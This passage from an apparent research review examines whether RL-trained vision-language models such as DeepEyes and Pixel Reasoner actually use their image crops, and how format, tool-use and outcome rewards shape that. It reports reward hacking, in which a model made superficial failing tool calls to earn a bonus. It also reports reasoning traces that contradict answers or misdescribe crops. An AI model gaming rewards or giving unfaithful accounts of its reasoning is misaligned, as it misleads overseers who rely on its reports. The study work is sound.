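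There is a third estimate for V* Bench. Besides swapping crops, Zhao and colleagues checked what the models wrote about their own first crops. DeepEyes correctly reported whether the target was there for 73.9% of them. It was right about every crop that contained the target and about only 5.9% of those that missed it. If $p$ is the share of crops that contained the target, then

$$0.739 = 1 \times p + 0.059 \times (1 - p)$$

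and $p$ is about 0.72. The same calculation gives 0.52 for Pixel Reasoner. These shares are higher than those of Hou and colleagues, in part perhaps because they cover all answers and not just correct ones, but DeepEyes is again ahead.

### Judging the text

A judge can also read what the model writes. Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025), in *Journey Before Destination*, did this for models that reason only in text and never crop. Their judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, first writes a description of the picture. It then splits the reasoning into steps and labels each one as perception, meaning that it reports something in the picture, or as reasoning, meaning that it draws a conclusion from earlier steps. Only perception steps can be true or false of the picture, so the judge marks only those as faithful or unfaithful. The score is the unfaithful perception rate:

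$$\mathrm{UPR} = \frac{\text{unfaithful perception steps}}{\text{all perception steps}}$$

ThinkLite-VL, a model with 7 billion parameters, had a rate of 8.4% on MMVP, a set of 300 questions about visual details that models tend to miss. Its rate was 13.4% on the perception questions of MMEvalPro and 22.0% on HallusionBench, which tests for false descriptions. Three other models of the same size had rates between 6.9% and 11.8% on MMVP.

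To test the judge, two of the researchers labelled 300 of ThinkLite-VL's traces and compared their counts with the judge's. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.93 for the number of perception steps and 0.69 for the number of unfaithful ones. Uppaal and colleagues treat anything above 0.6 as acceptable. But the comparison is between totals for each trace, and a typical trace had 0.6 unfaithful steps. The judge could flag the wrong sentence and still get the total right, so 0.69 may overstate how well it identifies unfaithful steps.

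This measure also shows only whether a sentence is true of the picture. As Uppaal and colleagues acknowledge, a model may go straight from the picture to the answer and write the reasoning as a justification. Models that crop raise a further problem, because a judge with the original photograph would mark DeepEyes's remark about the rubber glove as faithful, although DeepEyes wrote it after zooming in on noise.

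### Good crops without influence, bad crops with it

Suppose the cyclist's helmet is red, and the model can identify the colour from the whole picture. It zooms in on the right spot, gets back a sharp image of the helmet and answers "red". The crop is relevant and sufficient, so the judge gives it full marks, and the rollout also passes Hou and colleagues' test. But the model still answers "red" when an experimenter replaces the crop with noise, so the crop made no difference to the answer.

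Now suppose the model zooms in on a different cyclist, in a blue helmet, and answers "blue". The crop probably passes on relevance, since it shows a blue helmet, but it fails on sufficiency, because a judge who sees only that crop would also give the wrong answer, "blue". Hou and colleagues exclude the rollout from their score because the answer is wrong, even though the crop decided that answer and the model might have said "red" if the crop had been replaced with noise.

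When Liu and colleagues corrupted the crops, some wrong answers became right. DeepEyes had a visual effect close to zero, even though its crops contain the target well over half the time.

The model has to write a crop's coordinates before it receives the crop, which helps explain that combination. Because DeepEyes's crops cover less than 1% of the picture, its first crop could hardly contain the target so often unless the model had already found the object in the whole picture. A model that has found an object can often name its colour too. A first crop that contains the target is therefore evidence about what the model saw before it zoomed in.

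Hou and colleagues knew that a correct crop need not be used, and ran a corruption test of their own on V* Bench. They counted every change in the model's behaviour, including changes from one wrong answer to another. When they replaced the crops with random ones, the results were:

| Model | Reasoning text changed | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 28.3% | 1.0% |
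| CodeV | 82.7% | 8.9% |

DeepEyes beats Pixel Reasoner in every judged test on V* Bench. Pixel Reasoner's text responds to the crop about five times as often as DeepEyes's text, but its answers respond less than DeepEyes's answers do. Which model uses its crops more therefore depends on whether we measure the text or the answers.

Hou and colleagues found that CodeV had the best-aimed crops of the models they tested, and they conclude from the third row that it relies on them. Zhao and colleagues' results make that doubtful. In 84.1% of the cases where CodeV's first crop contained the target, its text stated that the target was absent. The text changes when the crop does, so it depends on the crop in some way, but CodeV is not reading its crops properly if it misreports most of those that contain the target.

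In *FaithEyes*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) gave models feedback after each crop from a much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, which judged the crop helpful or unhelpful and gave a short reason. Without any retraining, this raised Thyme's accuracy on V* Bench from 82.7% to 85.8% and DeepEyes's from 84.3% to 86.2%. They infer that the verdict supplied information the models had failed to extract from the crop. That may be so, but the gain for DeepEyes is about four questions, and its accuracy on HR-Bench 8K fell by 2.3 points. The written reason could also give away part of the answer, since a stronger model that explains why a crop is helpful may well mention what is in it.

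### Better crops and better answers

Liu and colleagues plotted relevance and sufficiency against accuracy for DeepEyes, Pixel Reasoner and several models they had trained, separately for each type of question, and found no consistent relation. The relation was even less stable for sufficiency than for relevance. On V* Bench, for example, DeepEyes's sufficiency was 18 points higher than Pixel Reasoner's, but its accuracy on the questions where it zoomed was less than two points higher. The mismatch is even clearer in Hou and colleagues' results, where DeepEyes and CodeV both scored 84.8% on V* Bench, but CodeV combined a correct answer with a passing crop on 68.0% of questions and DeepEyes on 49.7%.

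The plot contains only a handful of models, all of similar size, so a weak relation could easily not show up. But we should not expect a strong relation on questions that the model can answer from the whole image.

The text scores follow a similar pattern. Of the four models that Uppaal and colleagues tested on MMVP, OpenVLThinker had the highest rate of unfaithful perception and the highest accuracy (50.7%), while MM-Eureka had the lowest rate and the lowest accuracy (30.7%). They also had ThinkLite-VL rewrite the steps that a second model flagged as unfaithful. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged the steps, the rate of unfaithful perception fell from 8.4% to 1.7% and accuracy rose from 35.0% to 39.7%. When Qwen2.5-VL-72B flagged them, the rate fell to 2.1%, but accuracy dropped to 32.0%.

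## The view that format rewards and tool-use bonuses cause unfaithfulness

DeepEyes zooms in on the image for most questions, but the crops rarely change its answers. Liu and colleagues think it zooms in because training rewards it for including a returned image, regardless of what the image shows. In their view, the model therefore learns to include images without learning to use them.

### The argument from presence

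Liu and colleagues make the argument in a few sentences. Laid out as premises, it goes like this:

1. Training pays for the presence of a returned image, whatever the image shows.
2. Early in training, the model is bad at choosing and reading crops and much better at reasoning in text.
3. At that stage, the easiest way to earn the full reward is to crop something arbitrary, ignore the result and get the answer by reasoning in text.
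4. The habit persists, so the finished model still ignores its crops.

Reasoning in text here includes describing what the model sees in the original picture.

Liu and colleagues add that the problem is worse on easy questions, where a crop helps little. The arithmetic of GRPO supports this. If the model answers an easy question correctly in all 16 rollouts and zooms during eight of them, the rollouts differ only in the bonus for zooming, $b$. The mean reward is $b/2$ above the lower reward and the standard deviation is also $b/2$, so each rollout with a zoom has an advantage of +1 and each of the others has −1. The size of $b$ cancels out, so on such a question a tiny bonus pushes the model towards zooming as strongly as a large one.

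### The two reward formulas

For a rollout $\tau$, Zheng and colleagues gave DeepEyes the reward

$$R(\tau) = R_{\mathrm{acc}}(\tau) + R_{\mathrm{format}}(\tau) + \mathbb{1}[R_{\mathrm{acc}}(\tau) > 0]\, R_{\mathrm{tool}}(\tau)$$

The terms are the outcome reward, the format reward and the tool-use bonus. The factor in front of the bonus makes it zero if the answer is wrong. Zheng and colleagues do not state the sizes of the three terms, so we call them $a$, $f$ and $b$.

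Pixel Reasoner's bonus works differently. Su, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel Reasoner*, call it a curiosity reward and define the total as

$$r' = r + \alpha \max(H - \mathrm{RaPR},\, 0)\, \mathbb{1}_{\mathrm{PR}} + \beta \min(N - n,\, 0)$$

Here $r$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. RaPR is the share of rollouts on the same question that use a visual operation (zooming in on an image or selecting frames from a video). $\mathbb{1}_{\mathrm{PR}}$ is 1 if this rollout uses one, and $n$ is the number it uses. The middle term rewards using an operation, but only while the share is below the threshold $H$. The last term penalizes each operation beyond $N$.

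Su and colleagues sampled eight rollouts per question and set $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.05$, $H = 0.3$ and $N = 1$. If one rollout zooms, it gets a bonus of 0.5 × (0.3 − 1/8) = 0.0875. If two zoom, each gets 0.025. If three or more zoom, the share of rollouts that zoom exceeds $H$ and the bonus is zero.

The formulas give these rewards, assuming that every DeepEyes rollout follows the required layout:

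| Rollout | DeepEyes | Pixel Reasoner, at most one of eight zooms | Pixel Reasoner, three or more of eight zoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful crop, correct answer | $a + f + b$ | 1.0875 | 1 |
| Useless crop, correct answer | $a + f + b$ | 1.0875 | 1 |
| No crop, correct answer | $a + f$ | 1 | 1 |
| Useless crop, then useful crop, correct answer | $a + f + b$ | 1.0375 | 0.95 |
| Useless crop, wrong answer | $f$ | 0.0875 | 0 |
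| No crop, wrong answer | $f$ | 0 | 0 |

When the answer is correct, both formulas give a useless crop the same reward as a useful one. Pixel Reasoner's penalty also slightly discourages careful searching, since a rollout that misses the object and zooms again receives 0.05 less than one that misses it and answers anyway.

The reward formulas differ most when the answer is wrong. Suppose all eight of Pixel Reasoner's rollouts fail on a hard question, and one zoomed in on empty sky. That rollout earns 0.0875 and the others earn nothing, so GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.65. A single correct answer among eight would get the same advantage if no rollout zoomed. Under DeepEyes's formula, the wrong rollouts would all earn $f$, so the model would learn nothing from the question.

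### Why the developers added a bonus

Both groups found that their models stopped zooming without a tool-use bonus. When Su and colleagues trained their warm-started model without the curiosity bonus, the share of rollouts with a visual operation fell from about 55% to zero in 240 training steps. They call this a learning trap and give two reasons. The model's early attempts at visual operations often fail, so it gets more negative feedback for them than for reasoning in text. Many training questions also don't need visual operations, so the model can skip them or ignore their results.

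Zheng and colleagues compared three versions of DeepEyes. Without a bonus for zooming, the model soon stopped zooming but still scored 87.4% on V* Bench, about five questions short of the full version's 90.1%. When they gave the bonus for any zoom, whether or not the answer was correct, the model kept zooming at a low and constant rate. Only the full version, which required a correct answer for the bonus, zoomed more as training went on.

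These results are good evidence that the models make crops only because of the bonus, but they don't establish that the bonus makes the models ignore those crops. Without the bonus, the models stopped making crops rather than using them better.

### "Only the format" is too strong

Even if "format" means including images, Liu and colleagues go too far in saying that the reward pays only for that. Both formulas also pay for a correct answer, and this gives the model an indirect reason to crop well. Let $p_1$ be the chance that DeepEyes answers correctly after a useful crop, and $p_0$ the chance after a useless one. The expected rewards are $f + p_1(a + b)$ and $f + p_0(a + b)$, so on average a useful crop is worth

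$$(p_1 - p_0)(a + b)$$

more than a useless one. Without the bonus, the difference would be only $(p_1 - p_0)\,a$. Because DeepEyes gets its bonus only for correct answers, the bonus *raises* the value of a good crop on questions where the crop matters. If the model can answer just as well from the whole picture, $p_1$ equals $p_0$ and the incentive disappears. The first premise is therefore accurate about the bonus but not about the reward as a whole, which does pay for a crop's content when the answer depends on it.

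If a reward causes the useless crops, it is much more likely to be the tool-use bonus than the format reward. DeepEyes is instructed to call a tool only if it needs one, so a rollout with no crop can still earn the full format reward. The version of DeepEyes trained without the bonus kept its format reward but stopped zooming. Pixel Reasoner's reward formula has no format term, yet its crops still have little effect on its answers on V* Bench. A format reward was therefore not enough to sustain useless crops in DeepEyes, and it was not necessary for them in Pixel Reasoner.

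### Weak early zooming and reward hacking

Some direct evidence supports the claim that models start out bad at zooming. Before training Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Su and colleagues gave it instructions for the visual operations. It used them in 20.2% of rollouts and was right in 23.2% of those, compared with 49.5% when it reasoned only in text. Much of the gap came from calls that failed to run, which occurred in 40.6% of the rollouts with a visual operation. Without those rollouts, accuracy was about 39%. The model may also have used the operations on harder questions, so these figures probably overstate how badly it read the images it got back.

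Su and colleagues also saw a model collect the bonus without using the images. Their normal warm start included traces with deliberate mistakes, in which the model first looks at the wrong region and then corrects itself. They trained another version without those traces. Under the same curiosity reward, this version used visual operations increasingly often, and a growing share of the calls failed. It ignored the error messages and still reached correct answers by reasoning in text. Su and colleagues call this reward hacking, since the model earned the bonus for a superficial call and the outcome reward for an answer that did not depend on that call.

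This is very close to what Liu and colleagues describe. Here the reward stayed the same and the warm start made the difference, because tool calls rarely failed in the version warm-started with self-correction traces. That version may still have read its images poorly, since a call can run without error and return a crop that the model then ignores. But the result suggests that a bonus for calling a tool does more damage when the model has not learned what to do after a bad crop.

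### Does the early habit persist?

The last premise fits the evidence least well. If DeepEyes had learned early to make arbitrary crops and then stuck with them, its crops should have stayed bad. Zheng and colleagues measured how well its boxes matched hand-drawn ones by dividing the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. The match was poor in the first 20 of 80 training steps, improved between steps 20 and 45, and stayed high after that, while the model made fewer calls.

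The model's descriptions of the crops got worse over the same kind of training. Zhao and colleagues repeated DeepEyes's training and tested the model along the way. At first, it claimed to see the target in 51.7% of the crops that lacked it and denied seeing it in 24.6% of the crops that contained it, so it was unreliable but could tell the two apart to some extent. By the end, it claimed to see the target in every crop. Its tool-free accuracy on V* Bench rose from 71.9% to 83.3% in the same run.

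So the model lost an ability it partly had, rather than simply keeping a bad habit from the start. Better aim may have contributed to this. Once most crops contain the target, a model that always writes that it can see the target is usually right, and neither the bonus nor the outcome reward penalises the exceptions. We can fit the argument from presence to this result if we drop the idea of an early trap and say instead that the reward never encourages the model to read its crops carefully. But then we have as much reason to suspect the outcome reward as the bonus, and the repeat run cannot separate their effects because the model trained under both. Zhao and colleagues blame training questions that don't require zooming.

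Pixel Reasoner raises a different difficulty for this view. Its bonus is zero on any question where at least three of the eight rollouts use a visual operation. About 55% of rollouts used one when reinforcement learning began and about 80% did late in training, so the model was probably earning no bonus on most questions. The bonus stops the model from giving up on the tool, but it can hardly explain why tool use rose so far above the 30% threshold. Su and colleagues take the rise as a sign that the model had begun to benefit from its visual operations.

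### A format reward that seems to have helped

In *Look-Back*, Yang, Niu and colleagues (2026) deliberately rewarded their model for including a section to check its reasoning against the original picture, and they report that this worked. The model reasons in text and gets no new images, and models of this kind attend less and less to the picture as their text gets longer. When prompted to write this separate "back" section, Qwen2.5-VL-7B did so in only about 62% of responses, so the researchers turned to training.

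They first gave the model a warm start on 10,000 of its own reasoning traces, into which OpenAI's o4-mini had inserted checks against the picture. They then ran GRPO with a changed format reward:

$$R = 0.1 \times R_{\mathrm{format}} + R_{\mathrm{accuracy}}$$

$R_{\mathrm{format}}$ is 1 if the response contains a back section in the right layout, 0.667 if it has the ordinary layout without one, and 0 otherwise. Including the section therefore adds about 0.033 to the reward, regardless of what the model writes in it or whether the answer is correct.

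Inside the back sections, 4.23% of the model's attention went to the picture, compared with 2.96% in the rest of its reasoning. Attention means how heavily the model weights each part of its input as it generates a token. Average accuracy over eight benchmarks was 65.7% with ordinary GRPO and 67.6% with the better of two Look-Back versions. When Yang and colleagues left out the warm start but kept the changed reward, the better version still scored 66.7%, so the reward seems to account for about half the gain.

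This is decent evidence that a format reward can help a model reason, but weaker evidence that it makes the reasoning faithful, because attention to the picture does not establish that the picture changed the answer. Yang and colleagues also report that many correct answers became wrong when they corrupted the visual analysis in the back sections. But that analysis is text, so the test measures something like the effect of the text. A model that follows its own description of a picture would fail in the same way whether or not it had looked again.

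The same method failed on an older model, Qwen2-VL, which earned the reward by writing empty back sections. Yang and colleagues suspect that this model lacked the ability to re-examine a picture. Together with the failed calls in Pixel Reasoner's training, this supports a narrower version of the argument, that rewarding a model just for including a step makes it practise the step if it can already do it fairly well, but produces an empty imitation if it can't.

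### The prediction

If rewarding the mere presence of a tool call or the required format causes unfaithfulness, then increasing that reward should make the returned images worse. With the starting model, warm start and questions held fixed, adding a tool-use bonus to the outcome and format rewards should produce crops that contain the evidence less often. Replacing that bonus with a reward for the crop's content should produce crops that contain the evidence more often.

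Comparing DeepEyes with Pixel Reasoner cannot settle whether these rewards cause unfaithfulness. Pixel Reasoner receives its bonus even for wrong answers, which should make its crops worse, but the bonus switches off early, which should make them better. The two models were also trained on different questions, and only Pixel Reasoner had a warm start. Liu and colleagues ran a more direct test by training the same warm-started model under several rewards, and the sufficiency of its crops fell sharply under the curiosity bonus.

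## The view that outcome rewards cannot select for faithful reasoning

The outcome reward depends only on the final answer, so removing the tool-use bonus would still not directly reward a model for using its crops. Wang and colleagues found that models with different designs, training data and tools ignored their crops and planned tool calls badly. They suspect the common cause is reinforcement learning that rewards only the outcome, which they call the RL-trap hypothesis.

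### The RL-trap hypothesis

A rollout that uses its crop earns the same reward as one that ignores it if both reach the correct answer, so the reward can't select for using the crop. Redundant or misleading calls also don't lower the reward as long as the answer is correct. Wang and colleagues add that rewarding tool calls strengthens any effect that making a call has by itself, regardless of the image it returns.

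That addition applies to a tool-use bonus, because a pure outcome reward gives no credit for a call itself. DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner both received such a bonus, so their training wasn't "outcome-only". Pixel Reasoner's reward also deducts 0.05 for each extra operation, which penalizes wasted calls.

Wang and colleagues present the RL trap as a hypothesis, and say that testing it would take matched training runs that differ only in the reward, which their audit doesn't include. The models' shared type of training is weak evidence that the training caused the problem, because the models have other things in common. At least four of the six belong to the Qwen family or started from a Qwen model.

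### A group of eight rollouts

Suppose a model answers the question about the cyclist's helmet eight times and zooms in every time. Five of the answers are correct. In two of those five rollouts the model read the colour from the crop, and in the other three it ignored the crop and used the whole picture. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so the advantages are

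$$\hat{A}_{\text{correct}} = \frac{1 - 0.625}{0.484} = +0.77 \qquad \hat{A}_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{0 - 0.625}{0.484} = -1.29$$

All five correct rollouts get +0.77. GRPO therefore reinforces a correct rollout that ignored the crop just as strongly as one that read it.

### Equal rewards imply indifference

This does not show that training pushes the model away from its crops, because the example leaves out whether the model used the crop in the three wrong rollouts. If it ignored the crop in all three, the rollouts that used a crop average +0.77 and the rest average −0.26, so training favours using the crop. If it used the crop in two of the three, the averages are −0.26 with the crop and +0.26 without it, so training favours ignoring it.

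What matters is whether using the crop makes a correct answer more likely. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, derived the general formula for text-only models, comparing sound reasoning with unsound reasoning. The same algebra works for crops. Let $p$ be the share of rollouts that use the crop, $\alpha$ their accuracy, $\beta$ the accuracy of the others, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards. In a large group, the average advantages are

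$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{A} \mid \text{used}] = \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \qquad \mathbb{E}[\hat{A} \mid \text{ignored}] = \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

Suppose half the rollouts use the crop, and the model is right 80% of the time when it does and 50% of the time when it doesn't. The mean reward is 0.65 and $\sigma$ is 0.477, so the normalized reward averages +0.31 for rollouts that use the crop and −0.31 for the others. Training makes using the crop more common, even though the reward has no term for crops. If accuracy is the same either way, both averages are zero and the reward favors neither, though the share of rollouts that use the crop may still drift by chance.

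The same objection applies to Wang and colleagues' claim that the lack of a penalty rewards wasted tool calls. A call that doesn't change the expected reward has an average advantage of zero.

Outcome rewards select for using the crop to the extent that it improves accuracy, so the claim that they *cannot* select for faithful reasoning is too strong. Outcome rewards alone do not explain why a model learns to ignore its crops.

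### An easier route to the answer

The model may start out better at answering without the crop. Then $\alpha$ is smaller than $\beta$, and the signs in the formula reverse. Before training, Su and colleagues' model was less than half as accurate with visual operations as without them. If those average accuracies held on a single question, rollouts with an operation would have an average advantage of −0.42, and rollouts without one would have +0.11. The outcome reward would then train the model to avoid the tool, which is consistent with the finding that models stopped zooming when their developers left out the bonus.

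Liu and colleagues argue that, with a bonus, such a model earns the most reward by making the call and ignoring the result. On this account, the bonus keeps the model making calls, while the outcome reward discourages it from relying on them.

The model could keep ignoring most of its crops even after it becomes able to read them well. GRPO can only reinforce behavior that appears in the group of rollouts. If the model uses its crop in 2% of rollouts, a group of eight has a $0.98^8$, or about 85%, chance of containing no crop use. On most questions, GRPO would then have no crop use to reinforce, however useful the crop was. "Trap" is a reasonable name for this, though it depends on the model rarely using its crops at the start as well as on the reward.

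If outcome rewards favour the crop only where it raises accuracy, as this view implies, unfaithful reasoning should be most common on easy questions, which the model can answer without the crop.

### Accuracy rises and consistency falls

The clearest evidence that outcome rewards can improve answers while making reasoning worse comes from models that reason about images in text, without cropping them. In *Faithful GRPO*, Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 45,000 example reasoning traces, then trained it with GRPO. Half the reward was for a correct answer and half for following the required format.

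Language models judged each trace for consistency and grounding. A trace is consistent if its reasoning leads to the tested model's answer, whether or not the reasoning is true of the picture. Grounding is the share of the trace's claims about the picture that are accurate.

Over 1,000 training steps, average accuracy on seven sets of spatial questions rose from 57.7% to 65.1%, while the share of reasoning traces that contradicted their own answer rose from 7.4% to 26.1% (the abstract gives 24.5%). In one case, the trained model reasoned that the answer was a lamp and then answered "box", which was correct. Grounding at the end of training was 72.7%, so more than a quarter of the claims about the pictures were false.

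An inconsistent trace cannot be a full account of what produced the answer, so a rise in inconsistency is fairly good evidence of declining faithfulness, although a consistent trace can still be a rationalisation.

The rise in inconsistency also looks too large for a reward that favored neither consistent nor inconsistent reasoning, and the accuracy figures suggest why the reward might have favored inconsistency. Before any of this training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 64.2% when it answered directly but 59.7% when prompted to reason first. Such a model can earn more reward by learning to answer from the picture when its written reasoning goes wrong, which would raise both accuracy and inconsistency. Kancheti and colleagues did not test this explanation.

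### Training with constraints

They did test a remedy. Their method, also called Faithful GRPO, maximises the ordinary reward subject to minimum averages for consistency ($R_C$), grounding ($R_S$) and the match between the boxes named in the trace and the correct regions ($R_G$):

$$\max\; \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{task}}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[R_C] \ge 0.95,\;\; \mathbb{E}[R_S] \ge 0.95,\;\; \mathbb{E}[R_G] \ge 0.7$$

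In practice, the program computes a separate group advantage for each quantity and adds them up:

$$\hat{A} = \hat{A}_{\text{task}} + \lambda_C \hat{A}_C + \lambda_S \hat{A}_S + \lambda_G \hat{A}_G$$

Each weight $\lambda$ starts at 1, rises while its average is below the minimum, and falls once the average is above it. For example, if only 75% of the correct answers in a batch have consistent traces, $\lambda_C$ rises by 0.05 × (0.95 − 0.75) = 0.01. The consistency and grounding averages count only correct answers, so the model can't satisfy those constraints with coherent wrong answers.

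The results for several versions, in per cent, were:

| Training | Accuracy | Traces that contradict the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and layout only | 65.2 | 26.1 |
| Consistency and box scores added to the reward | 65.0 | 4.2 |
| Consistency and box scores multiplied into the reward | 63.5 | 19.6 |
| Separate advantages, fixed weights | 66.3 | 1.1 |
| Separate advantages, adjustable weights | 67.2 | 1.7 |

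Grounding rose to 86.0% in the full version. GPT-5.4, which was not the judge used in training, scored the final models, so the model had not simply learned to score well with its training judge.

Adding the scores to the reward removed more than four fifths of the contradictions and lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. Kancheti and colleagues say this sacrifices accuracy, but the loss is small. The main benefit of the more elaborate method is two points of accuracy. That method made the model both more accurate and more consistent, so the ordinary reward allowed the model to improve either by ignoring its written reasoning or while staying consistent with it.

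The plain and constrained runs started from the same warm-started model, so this is close to the matched comparison that Wang and colleagues ask for. But the runs produced text about pictures, and no tool returned an image.

### Misleading captions and false starts

Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) saw a similar decline in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, a workshop paper at CVPR, a computer vision conference. (They are not the Zhao and colleagues who swapped DeepEyes's crops.) They define faithfulness as consistency between the trace and the answer, which they note is weaker than Jacovi and Goldberg's definition.

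They first tested five models that other groups had trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning. They added either a false caption to the question or a false opening to the model's reasoning. If the question asked how many chairs were in a picture, the caption might give the wrong number. Both changes reduced accuracy substantially. The models that held up best also contradicted themselves most, often giving the right answer after reasoning towards a wrong one.

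An example in the supplementary material shows why an outcome reward might encourage this. A model reasoned at some length that a room had one curtain, then correctly answered that it had two. In training, that rollout would have earned the full reward for a correct answer, while an answer that followed from the reasoning would not have.

Zhao, Shah and colleagues also replaced the models' reasoning with a line of filler. Across five models and five benchmarks, accuracy changed by less than 2.3 points in 23 of the 25 comparisons and rose by more than five points in the other two. The models mostly didn't need their written reasoning to answer these questions, and when a model doesn't need its reasoning, outcome rewards should not depend on it.

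The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B themselves, with a reward of 0.1 for the right format alone and 1 for the right format and a correct answer. As accuracy rose, consistency generally fell. Mixing true and false captions into the training questions made the model better at resisting false captions but didn't stop the decline in consistency. Rewarding only answers that were both correct and consistent preserved consistency, but when the researchers combined this reward with the captions, the model resorted to shortcuts such as following the true captions.

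They warn that results varied widely between training runs that differed only in the random seed, sometimes more than between sets of training questions. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of when models should hold back from acting, three runs with the same accuracy reward also differed more from one another than runs with different rewards did. A matched comparison with one run per reward could therefore mislead, and Kancheti and colleagues plot only one training curve for each reward.

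The closed models in Zhao, Shah and colleagues' tests, including o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, contradicted themselves much less. Contradictory reasoning is evidently avoidable on these questions, but because OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained o3, we can't tell from this result whether a different reward was the reason.

### Text-only models

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints about the answer to text questions and checked whether models that used a hint mentioned it. Models trained with reinforcement learning mentioned the hint less than 20% of the time, according to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026).

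Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, cite the same work as showing that reasoning becomes more informative early in outcome training, and that the improvement then levels off or reverses. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), also reports early gains in faithfulness followed by a plateau. This pattern doesn't fit a simple push towards unfaithfulness, which should operate from the start.

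Xiong and colleagues repeated the experiment on two small models, rewarding only correct answers and format. Another model read each trace and judged whether an intervention such as a hint had influenced the answer. To get the score, they multiplied the share of real influences the judge caught by the share of cases without influence that it correctly cleared, so 80% and 75% would give 0.6. Training on mathematics raised the score by 0.11 within the first 300 steps, but the score fell by 0.04 over the next 500. Training on a mixture of subjects raised it by 0.15 in the first period and 0.09 in the second. The early figures use the best checkpoint of the first 300 steps, so chance probably inflated them somewhat.

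Xiong and colleagues attribute even the gains mainly to less varied output and more attention to the prompt, rather than to answers that depend more on the trace. In other text-only tests, *FaithRL* (2026) reports no meaningful gain in faithful steps from plain GRPO, and *RFEval* (2026) finds that outcome training can reduce faithfulness.

Wen and colleagues are more optimistic. They used a language model to check a mathematics model's reasoning before and after outcome training, and found that training made the mathematics model more likely to produce both correct reasoning and a correct answer. This supports their formula, but the model may not have used that reasoning to reach its answer.

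Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured that dependence directly. They cut off the reasoning after each token, forced an answer and recorded the probability of the model's final answer. If $p_k$ is that probability after $k$ of $T$ tokens, the causal importance of the reasoning is

$$\mathrm{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}(p_k,\, p_T)$$

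JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. It is close to zero for a model that is as sure of its answer before reasoning as afterward.

Qwen2.5-3B was trained on 40 kinds of puzzle and calculation. The causal importance of the reasoning fell on 19 of them, and on 18 it ended below 0.1. It rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. The near-even split suggests that training had no consistent effect on whether the model used its reasoning, rather than generally discouraging it.

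### Easy questions and unhelpful reasoning

The prediction that unfaithfulness is concentrated on easy questions has mixed support. Wang and colleagues found that crops had almost no effect on saturated calls, which fits the prediction but follows partly from how their measure is defined. But DeepEyes also did not use its crops on the hard questions in VisualProbe. Easy training questions could still be the cause, because behavior learned on them could carry over to hard ones.

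Other results don't fit the prediction. Kancheti and colleagues' ordinary model contradicted itself most on MindCube (57.1% of traces) and OmniSpatial (44.0%), the two benchmarks where it was also least accurate. Xiong and colleagues likewise found that reasoning was less informative on harder test questions.

The formula suggests looking at whether reasoning raises accuracy, not at how difficult the question is. Outcome rewards favour using the reasoning when it raises accuracy, and it may not do so because the question is easy or because the model reasons badly about a hard one. Yu and colleagues have evidence for this account. They trained a second set of models to answer directly, without reasoning. On tasks where the first models' reasoning had become vague and hardly affected the answer, the direct-answer models scored about five points higher on average. On the other tasks, the models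 trained with reasoning scored 18 points higher.

They also showed that the same outcome reward can have opposite effects depending on where the model starts. On eight tasks where the model had barely used its reasoning, the causal importance of that reasoning fell from about 0.1 to 0.05 during ordinary outcome training. When they first warm-started the model on 64 worked explanations from o3-mini, without the final answers, causal importance rose to about 0.4.

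## Explanations that do not rest on the reward

Yu and colleagues found that a warm start can reverse the effect of the same outcome reward, so the reward can't be the full explanation. Other researchers point to models getting better at answering from the whole picture, what they learned before reinforcement learning, training questions that don't require a zoom, and weak vision. Some of these causes compete with the reward explanations, while others explain why using the crop fails to raise accuracy, which the outcome-reward view doesn't.

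### The crop becomes unnecessary

In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B with a crop-and-zoom tool. Only Qwen3-VL-8B had earlier training with the tool. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with no separate format reward or tool-use bonus. Both models trained on about 14,700 questions, four fifths of them from the training sets of Thyme and Mini-o3.

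The researchers tested each model at 21 checkpoints, from the start of training to step 1,600, on V* Bench, both versions of HR-Bench and three difficulty levels of VisualProbe. At each checkpoint they measured accuracy with the tool, $A_{\mathrm{tool}}$, and tool-free accuracy, $A_{\mathrm{free}}$. If $G = A_{\mathrm{tool}} - A_{\mathrm{free}}$ is the gap between them, progress with the tool splits into two parts:

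$$A_{\mathrm{tool}}(t) - A_{\mathrm{tool}}(0) = [A_{\mathrm{free}}(t) - A_{\mathrm{free}}(0)] + [G(t) - G(0)]$$

The first part is improvement that the model shows even without the tool. The second is the change in what the tool adds. Averaged over the six benchmarks, the results in per cent were:

| | Qwen2.5-VL, start | Qwen2.5-VL, end | Qwen3-VL, start | Qwen3-VL, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-free accuracy | 48.4 | 63.4 | 53.0 | 69.3 |
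| Accuracy with the tool | 41.9 | 65.4 | 61.2 | 74.2 |
| Gap | −6.4 | +2.0 | +8.3 | +4.9 |

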